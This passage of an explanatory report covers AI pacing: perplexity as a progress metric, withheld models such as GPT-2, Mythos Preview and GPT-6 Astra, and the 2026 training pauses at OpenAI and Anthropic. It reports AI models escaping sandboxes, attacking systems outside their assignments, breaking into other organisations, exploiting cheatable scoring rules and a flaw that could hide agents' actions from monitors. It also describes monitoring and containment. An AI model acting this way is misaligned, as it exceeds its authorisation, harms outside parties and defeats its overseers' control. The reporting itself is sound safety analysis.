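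The age of the test data could also make progress look faster than it was. If OpenAI collected the code recently, the test would include software libraries and coding styles that did not exist when OpenAI trained its older models. Newer models would then score better partly because their training data included more recent code. But this effect would more likely produce a gradual improvement than a sharp bend in early 2026.

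OpenAI could settle much of this by scoring the same 13 models on several other texts, old and new, and dividing the error by text length instead of token count. If the bend appeared on every text, Ord's worry would be much weaker.

### Progress that perplexity misses

The flat years make it hard to use the curve to judge how advanced AI is, because perplexity alone would suggest that OpenAI was making almost no progress. METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On three of the four measures Epoch AI studied, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

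Pachocki accepts that the measure doesn't capture gains made outside pretraining. In a list of its weaknesses, reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, he writes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is "missing at least half the picture".

Pachocki's defence is that pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. On this view, the company spent the flat years largely learning to use what its base models could already do. If so, perplexity may be an early sign of what post-training will achieve, and a model at 0.76 may have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because one can always call a new ability latent after it appears.

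A model can also get a lower score while making more mistakes, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models predict the same ten tokens. The first always ranks the correct token highest but gives it only a 55% chance, so it scores 0.60. The second gives the correct token a 99% chance nine times and a 5% chance once, when it ranks a wrong token highest. It scores 0.31, which is much better, despite making one more mistake than the first model.

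*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. The proof does not show how often this happens. Other tests leave little doubt that OpenAI's 2026 models are far better than GPT-4, so the problem matters more for small differences between models than for the general direction of the curve.

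### A test on one company's code

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Because the code is private, it is unlikely to have entered the training data from the internet, but outsiders can't repeat the test, check that the code stayed out of training or see whether OpenAI chose a flattering sample.

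Code is also a narrow sample of human knowledge. Pachocki concedes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. For newer models, skill at predicting code is directly relevant to cyberattacks and AI research but less relevant to medicine or persuasion, where developers would have to measure performance separately.

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this direct comparison because it had OpenAI's permission to use the data and its model uses the same tokenizer. But the result does not confirm the curve, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and tested its own model rather than OpenAI's.

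Suleyman cautions that other companies' scores will not be directly comparable, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports. He suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides a model's total error by the size of the text on disk, a size that is the same for every tokenizer. Companies would still need a common test text, kept secret from the people who choose the training data.

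Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their scores even if these can't yet be compared across companies, because each company's own trend would be informative. He quotes Nathan Calvin, who has no inside information but suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains such scores. Anthropic may be unable to publish them before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. If Anthropic's scores also fell steeply in 2026, it would be harder to attribute the bend to OpenAI's own delays in pretraining.

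### The unknown floor

Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted it. OpenAI matched the abilities to the scores afterwards, and almost any ability that appears while a score is falling can be matched to some value of that score. Mowshowitz accepts that scores and abilities are correlated but asks how much of the correlation is due to everything about AI improving over time.

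The prediction for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore hard to use. The middle of that range is 0.07 below 0.76, a drop nearly as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so it is reasonable to expect some new abilities. But Pachocki doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He arrived at the range by extrapolating from recent progress, not from a theory of what happens at a perplexity of 2, which happens to fall within it.

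A model can't reach a score of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. A programmer may call a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason anyone could infer from the rest of the file. This unpredictability, called the entropy of the data, sets the lowest score any model can reach. OpenAI does not know what that score is.

The next table uses three invented values for the floor. It shows how much of the avoidable error, the part above the floor, developers would have removed between GPT-3.5 and a model at 0.76.

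| Lowest possible score | Avoidable error for GPT-3.5 | Avoidable error at 0.76 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 47% |
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 29% |

Given the same scores, AI could be most of the way to the limit or less than a third of the way. If the floor were 0.70, models could approach the range where Pachocki expects new abilities but never get past its upper edge.

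Even if we knew the floor exactly, we would not know how far AI has left to go. The floor limits how well a model can predict OpenAI's code, but it does not necessarily limit what a model can do once it can reason, use tools and run for days. A model could become dangerous while still well above the floor, and one close to the floor could still be a poor scientist. The scale also has no reference point for human ability, whereas METR's time horizons are at least measured in hours of human work.

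Pachocki expects perplexity to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, but he thinks smaller falls will then bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, a flatter curve in 2027 would be hard to interpret. OpenAI might have finished catching up, its method might be reaching its limits, or its models might be improving as quickly as ever in ways that barely lower perplexity.

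## Models held back from release: GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Developers can't predict from log-perplexity what their next model will be able to do, so some of the best-known delays have come after training, when the company could test the finished model. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce large amounts of fake text. In 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at breaking into computers. GPT-2 proved nearly harmless, while Mythos Preview did well enough in a British government test to justify some fear. In both cases other developers had comparable models within about half a year.

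### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 could continue a piece of text with several realistic paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data. Synced (2019) reported that the main worry was that people would use the full model to write fake news stories. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped that waiting would allow time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to machines that write.

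The company then published a larger version every few months. Size is the number of parameters, roughly the weights that training adjusts. The last column shows the average rating out of 10 that people gave the model's text for credibility.

| Release | Parameters | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | no rating |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
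| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), by OpenAI staff and outside partners, explains that the gaps between releases gave them time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. This is close to the small-scale experiment that Gans recommends, because OpenAI could watch how people used the weaker versions before it published a stronger one. Waiting is also most likely to be worthwhile when a decision is irreversible, as publishing a model's weights is.

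### What OpenAI learned in nine months

The credibility ratings came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who also co-authored OpenAI's report. They gave the model the first sentence or two of a news story and paid people online to rate what it wrote. Doubling the model's size from 355 million parameters raised the rating by 0.65, but the next doubling added only 0.19. OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to release the full model.

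The comparison was less precise than the decimals suggest. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) reports that the researchers tested the three model sizes on three different dates, and that the first round had 125 people for each version of the story. If ratings typically vary by two points from person to person, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.19 between groups of that size. Still, the survey gave no evidence that the full model was much more convincing than the one already available.

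In another test by the same researchers, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had first picked out some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the model alone would probably have done worse.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideology. Such text was hard to detect. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had written in August that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

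The difference matters because most text comes from people. Suppose a website receives a million articles, 1% of them written by a machine. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written articles but also flags 49,500 that people wrote, so only 16% of the articles it flags are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, 91% of the flagged articles are.

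OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse. It saw people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Meanwhile, others used the smaller versions to build a program that completes computer code and a public website for trying out the model. The public therefore lost little from the delay, and OpenAI's partners could study the full version before its release.

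### Copies of GPT-2

OpenAI could delay its own model, but it could not stop others from building similar ones. By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of OpenAI's largest. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI decided not to release their own system, Grover.

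In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2* (2019). They estimated that it had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing. This made a model like GPT-2 publicly available six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released its own full-size version.

OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August. It said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of staged release. The last ten weeks of the delay therefore provided practice in staged release but hardly any protection.

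People still disagree about whether delaying GPT-2 was prudent. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the 2019 fear overblown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos* (thezvi), agrees that GPT-2 was harmless but thinks the caution was highly reasonable because OpenAI did not know what it had. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is harsher. It says GPT-2 began a long series of warnings that also worked as advertising, and points out that Amodei led the research team that built the model.

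Mowshowitz is right that we should judge OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 by what it knew in February 2019. The delay had few downsides, and a public release could not be undone. Publicity may well have been a welcome side effect, but it can't have been the only purpose, because OpenAI also published results that made its fear look exaggerated. The fear was premature but not absurd, since by 2026 AI could out-persuade human experts.

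Three years later Amodei, by then running Anthropic, held back a model entirely. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept testing it internally because he worried that a release would set off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimated that holding Claude back had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

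### Tying the delay to a threshold

In 2019, OpenAI had no test result on which to base a decision to withhold GPT-2, or to stop withholding it. Later safety frameworks were supposed to settle both questions in advance. Under these frameworks, a developer names a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and lists the safeguards it must have in place before it goes further with a model that reaches the threshold.

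Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, which required stronger protection against theft and misuse for more dangerous models. According to the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models improve faster than its safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies.

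Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment. Instead, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and reports on risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (TIME, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*).

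Kaplan's reasoning follows the economics of rivalry described earlier, in which a delay loses most of its value if a rival is likely to launch an equally dangerous system anyway. But Anthropic also meant the pledge to influence its rivals, and their similar policies suggest that it did. Dropping the pledge made it easier for them to drop their own policies.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model is "High" if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model is "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, that includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

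At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It was supposed to halt further development until it had specified them. Delaying a launch would not provide this protection during development. Under the framework, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, so here too the commitment depends partly on what rivals do.

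### Mythos Preview and its fifty partners

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it dropped the pause pledge. The timing could be a coincidence, since a company takes months to rewrite such a policy. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It did not offer the model to the public.

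Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a closed programme for organisations that defend important software. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* counted roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, the security company CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorgan Chase. They were to use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic wrote in the model's documentation that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so the company's most prominent delay was its own judgment call.

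Big Technology asked whether calling a model "most dangerous" had become a way to advertise it as "most powerful", and whether Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Mowshowitz believed the company because the world's biggest technology and security firms had joined and a false claim would quickly have backfired. But several of those firms had commercial ties to Anthropic.

The best independent evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over only by completing 32 steps in a row. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

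Long chains like this can make progress look sudden. If the steps were independent and the model had only one try at each, its chance of finishing would be

q^32

where q is the chance of completing a single step. A model that manages each step 90% of the time would finish only 3% of its attempts. At 96.3% per step, it would finish 30%. In reality a model can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so these are not estimates of AISI's results. But they show how a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does.

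A test on a simulated network can't establish how Mythos Preview would do against a company whose staff are watching for intruders. Even so, Anthropic had much stronger grounds for its fear than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI had worried about how people might use convincing text, whereas an outside laboratory had watched Mythos Preview carry out a simulated attack. The Stratechery article *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepted that the cautious rollout was justified, although Stratechery's writer, Ben Thompson, later criticised Amodei's call for pacing.

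### What the Mythos delay bought

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by the company's count. That is a substantial result, but a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Governments also had some warning, and the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly alerted major banks to the new risk soon after the announcement.

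Unauthorised users from an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, as *AI #165* (thezvi) noted, and Tech Trenches writes that they did so on the day of the announcement. This was less serious than a theft of the weights, which Anthropic could not have reversed, because it could still cut off access. In 2022 somebody leaked the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 12 days after its developer first offered controlled access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

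Anthropic made Mythos-class models generally available in June, with stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Thompson reported that people apparently got around those safeguards shortly afterwards. If so, defenders had a clear lead over the public of about two months, from April to June. The safeguards may have preserved part of that lead for longer, because attackers lose time getting around them and risk losing their accounts.

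Holding the model back mainly hurt those outside the programme. A small software firm could not use Mythos Preview to check its own products, though their flaws were as real as those in Apple's. Big Technology also asked who benefits when a few dominant companies get the most capable models first. Anthropic chose its own partners, whereas *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had suggested in 2021 that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Such a board would also protect outside testers, who may otherwise fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results.

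In October, Amodei listed the Mythos delay among nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially. He wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”*). He was defending Anthropic against a critic, and nobody outside the company can verify how long the lead was.

Anthropic still used the model itself. Its researchers had been working with Mythos Preview since at least March, when the company polled them about it. While customers waited, the company could use the model to develop later ones. Its staff also faced some of the danger. During internal testing, Mythos Preview escaped from its sandbox, an isolated test computer, and the researcher in charge learned of the escape from an email the model sent him while he was in a park.

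### How far behind the open models are

Keeping a model off the market gives protection only until someone else offers an equivalent. The most dangerous equivalent is an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Their tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, gave these results.

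| What they tested | Closed model with similar results | Its release | Lag | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Cyber ability | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Separate cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 7 months | AISI |

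AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag in cyber ability has shortened. The lag was longer for complete attacks than for individual skills, which suggests that open models learn individual skills before they can combine them. Another open model, Kimi K3, has since beaten GLM-5.2 in CAISI's cyber tests.

By mid-August Z.ai had already announced its next model, GLM-5.3, which Anthropic says nearly matches Mythos at building cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude. They have an interest in making a free competitor look reckless. But CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove its safeguards.

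Even Z.ai briefly held back GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company showed the model to vetted security partners and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Two weeks may be enough to warn a few large software makers, but it is very little time to fix the flaws they find.

Glasswing's partners therefore had Mythos Preview for four to five months before attackers could download a similar model. The restriction would also have slowed Z.ai down if open developers learn mainly from the answers of released models. In that case, they should need another four to seven months after a model's general release to match it. An open equivalent of Mythos would then have arrived between October 2026 and January 2027, but it came about two months before October.

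One case can't prove much, but it suggests that Z.ai made most of its progress without public access to Mythos. If rivals can progress without access to a model, its developer loses a month of its lead for every month it delays release. The delay only postpones the harm that later open models can do, unless defenders use the time to repair software with the model's help and so reduce that harm.

### GPT-6 Astra: "Critical" on Tuesday, on sale by Thursday

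OpenAI first treated a new model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. Six months later, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still unreleased. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI began rolling it out on 3 September.

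OpenAI had nearly four weeks to prepare after its first warning on 7 August, although it released Astra only two days after placing it in its most serious category of danger. It held back some abilities, not the whole model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers got Astra's full cyber capabilities, and that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

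OpenAI first gave this restricted version to selected organisations and planned to extend it within days to paying ChatGPT users and developers who build on its models. It also intends to give more organisations access with looser cyber restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

This arrangement restricts ordinary users much less than the Mythos delay did. A programmer or a lawyer gets nearly everything Astra can do, and mainly security specialists have to wait. But the arrangement depends on software that recognises dangerous requests, and a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, so the software can mistakenly block defenders or let attackers through.

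Refusing users' requests also does little to stop a model that attacks without being asked. AISI tested an early version of Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The released version has filters, so its rate may be much lower. But The Next Web's article appeared on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began, too late to inform customers' first decisions about the model.

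*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* says that serious research on a model's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, although the model had no demonstrated power to do serious harm. It released Astra less than four weeks after the first Critical warning. Commercial pressure probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI earned nothing from GPT-2, but by September 2026 it had close rivals and a business worth tens of billions of dollars a year. If open models still trail closed ones by the lag AISI measured, one will match Astra's cyber abilities between January and April 2027.

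### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but news broke on 28 September that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns.

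With GPT-6 Astra, the concern was that the model itself would cause harm, rather than that a criminal customer would misuse it. Vetting customers, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, does little to prevent this, because a trustworthy hospital or bank can't make an unreliable agent stay within its assignment. OpenAI would have to change the model's behaviour or limit what it can access. The decision to hold it back is easier to defend than the GPT-2 delay because it followed from a fault that testers had observed.

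It also makes continued internal use more worrying. A model that exceeds its authority may do so on OpenAI's own computers, where it could get at unreleased models and the tools for training them. Customers lost whatever improvements GPT-6.1 offered over Astra, but they kept Astra. OpenAI went on building stronger systems, and the scores that Pachocki published in November include GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model. (The company also paused some training that month for related reasons.)

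OpenAI has published no detailed account of the tests, so outsiders can't compare GPT-6.1's behaviour with that of the Astra model already on sale. OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 because it behaved markedly worse than Astra, or because the company had raised its standards after a summer of incidents. Customers would want to know which, because Astra might not meet the higher standards either.

### Anthropic's held releases in November 2026

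Anthropic is also holding back finished models. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models, so it delayed some launches until it could improve them.

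Several news reports that day confused the held releases with the six-week delay, which applies to the start of training for a future model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguishes the two. The held releases have no end date. Amodei did not give a test score that the classifiers must reach, and Anthropic decides when they are good enough.

The pause has also not stopped Anthropic from releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches lists these dates to argue that the company's current products arrived on schedule, and that its warnings tend to come close to a product launch or a funding round. A company that launches products this often will nearly always have a launch close to any announcement, so the pattern is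 weak evidence of intent. The writer admits that he can't prove anyone timed the warnings.

Investors didn't treat the announcements as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and ended the day up 15.9% (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Funds that follow a stock index also had to buy the shares that day, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Investors may have expected the delays to cost little, or thought a reputation for caution was worth more than a few weeks of sales.

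Amodei also disclosed, though most of the coverage did not mention it, that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. He did not name the model or give dates. With Mythos Preview, according to its system card, the company had held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting employees use an early version widely. The newer restriction seems to have gone further, and it comes closest to what critics of release delays have asked for. The public does not know what employees could still do with the restricted model, though METR and the other evaluators now working inside Anthropic may.

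## The training delays of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic

Delaying the release of a finished model does not reduce the risks of training and testing it. According to KTVU's list, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during security tests. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by stopping some of their training.

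Most of what outsiders know about these delays comes from the companies themselves, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Amodei's essay of 30 November.

| Delay | Dates | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
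| OpenAI, largest planned run | Until 28 August | One large reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements in force |
| OpenAI, most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and use with tools | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, risky training tasks | Several weeks in summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | A working monitor, plus manual review of some tasks |
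| Anthropic, next model | November to January at the earliest | The start of pretraining | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |

### OpenAI's summer halts

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then decided case by case which work could continue.

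The two-week halt was narrower, covering reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release while other AI research continued, according to Fortune (2026). Besides the attack, OpenAI cited the early warning about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, which had already led it to slow work on that model on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

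OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. In the meantime, it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the largest run about five and a half weeks after disclosing the attack, once it had decided for itself that the new requirements were in force. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

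### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an internal research model got past OpenAI's restrictions and briefly gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, as reported in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

Reports differ on the date of the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September, while TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives 20 September and cites OpenAI's own incident report. The length of the pause confirms the later date. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, which it described as 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The syndicated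 report probably left the zero off "20".

News reports also disagreed about the cause of the halt. Shortly before it became public, news broke that OpenAI's agents had overstepped their tasks on US government websites, and The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports the two together. But TechSpot notes that OpenAI's incident report links the halt to the separate escape on 20 September. The agents' actions on government websites may have added to the pressure on the company, but OpenAI did not give them as its reason.

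On 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models, with training now cut off from the internet. It did not mention restarting pretraining, so pretraining may have continued throughout.

### Anthropic's training environments

In reinforcement learning, a model practises in training environments, each made up of a task, a computer to work on, and a rule that scores the result. After Anthropic found that Claude had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests, it paused the higher-risk environments for its unreleased models. It also stopped outside cyber evaluations of those models and briefly stopped its own evaluations.

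During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In evaluations, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the training version to avoid rewarding models for learning to evade it. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some risky environments still needed a manual review or an improved monitor.

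Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from pretraining to safeguards. By Anthropic's account, this effort began in early April, and most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the reassignments together with the summer pause, which makes them look like a response to the July disclosures. Because they began earlier, they are evidence that the company was worried before the scandal, but they don't show how it used the pause.

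Another delay that spring attracted much less attention. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including broken tasks and scoring rules that a model could cheat.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

In the November delay, Amodei postponed the next model's pretraining to hold the company to a higher safety standard, and he will postpone it further if he is dissatisfied in January, WPXI reported. The delay did not follow any particular incident. Smaller research projects continue. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, technical employees are moving to safety, security and alignment projects, and the company is setting up computing systems that will better protect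 its weights from theft.

The six-week delay is therefore a minimum, and Anthropic decides when it ends. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued in August that pacing should give laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay them by a fixed amount. Anthropic's promise to extend the delay fits that idea, but it would be easier to check if the company published criteria like those its teams had to meet in the spring.

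Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a new frontier model and letting it help with research on its successors. The wait gives testers a chance to find serious faults before the model can pass them on, for instance by writing flawed training code. Mythos Preview received only a 24-hour review.

The wait probably slows research only slightly at present, because researchers can keep using older models. If a new model makes research 20% faster than its predecessor did, researchers who spend two weeks with the old model lose a little over two days, because the same work would take 11.7 days with the new one.

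The wait would matter more if AI began to shorten the time between models. Fourteen days is about 15% of the interval if a new model arrives every three months, and almost half if one arrives every month. If each model needs its predecessor's help, there can be no more than 26 generations in a year, however capable the models become. So the rule hardly slows today's research but could limit a runaway loop. Anthropic would also lose the most by keeping the rule during such a loop, and for now it can drop the rule whenever it likes.

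### Repairs to containment

Amodei had dismissed the 2023 pause partly because he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. In 2026, repairing containment was an obvious use of the time for both companies. Containment means the barriers and monitoring that stop a model from doing damage, whatever it is trying to do.

OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the activities it considered most dangerous. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. These measures are sensible but not advanced. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that keeping a close watch on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

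In September, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from isolated environments, reached the live internet and found software flaws unknown to the company. One was in Brotli, a compression tool that other widely used web software relies on, and Brotli's developers released updates after OpenAI reported the flaw. Weaker models could not have tested the defences nearly as well, which supports Amodei's view that time is worth more now than it was in 2023. But engineers could have cut risky training off from the internet years ago.

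OpenAI's August repairs did not prevent the September escape, which exploited a configuration error 23 days after the large run restarted. TechSpot reported that the company's kill switch also failed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had told Fortune (2026) at the start of September that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing". The escape suggests he was right. Barring internet access altogether is more restrictive than improving monitoring, but probably more reliable.

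On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

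Anthropic has also started to work with evaluators inside the company, as Amodei had promised in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, called this an excellent commitment but complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full access of an employee. Both companies have trade secrets to protect. Unless they find a way to give evaluators that access without exposing those secrets, outsiders can point out faults but will often have to take the companies' word that the faults have been corrected.

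### Did the models become better behaved?

Better containment does not change a model's aims. Progress on alignment would mean that models stopped trying to escape, or to harm others while finishing a task, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

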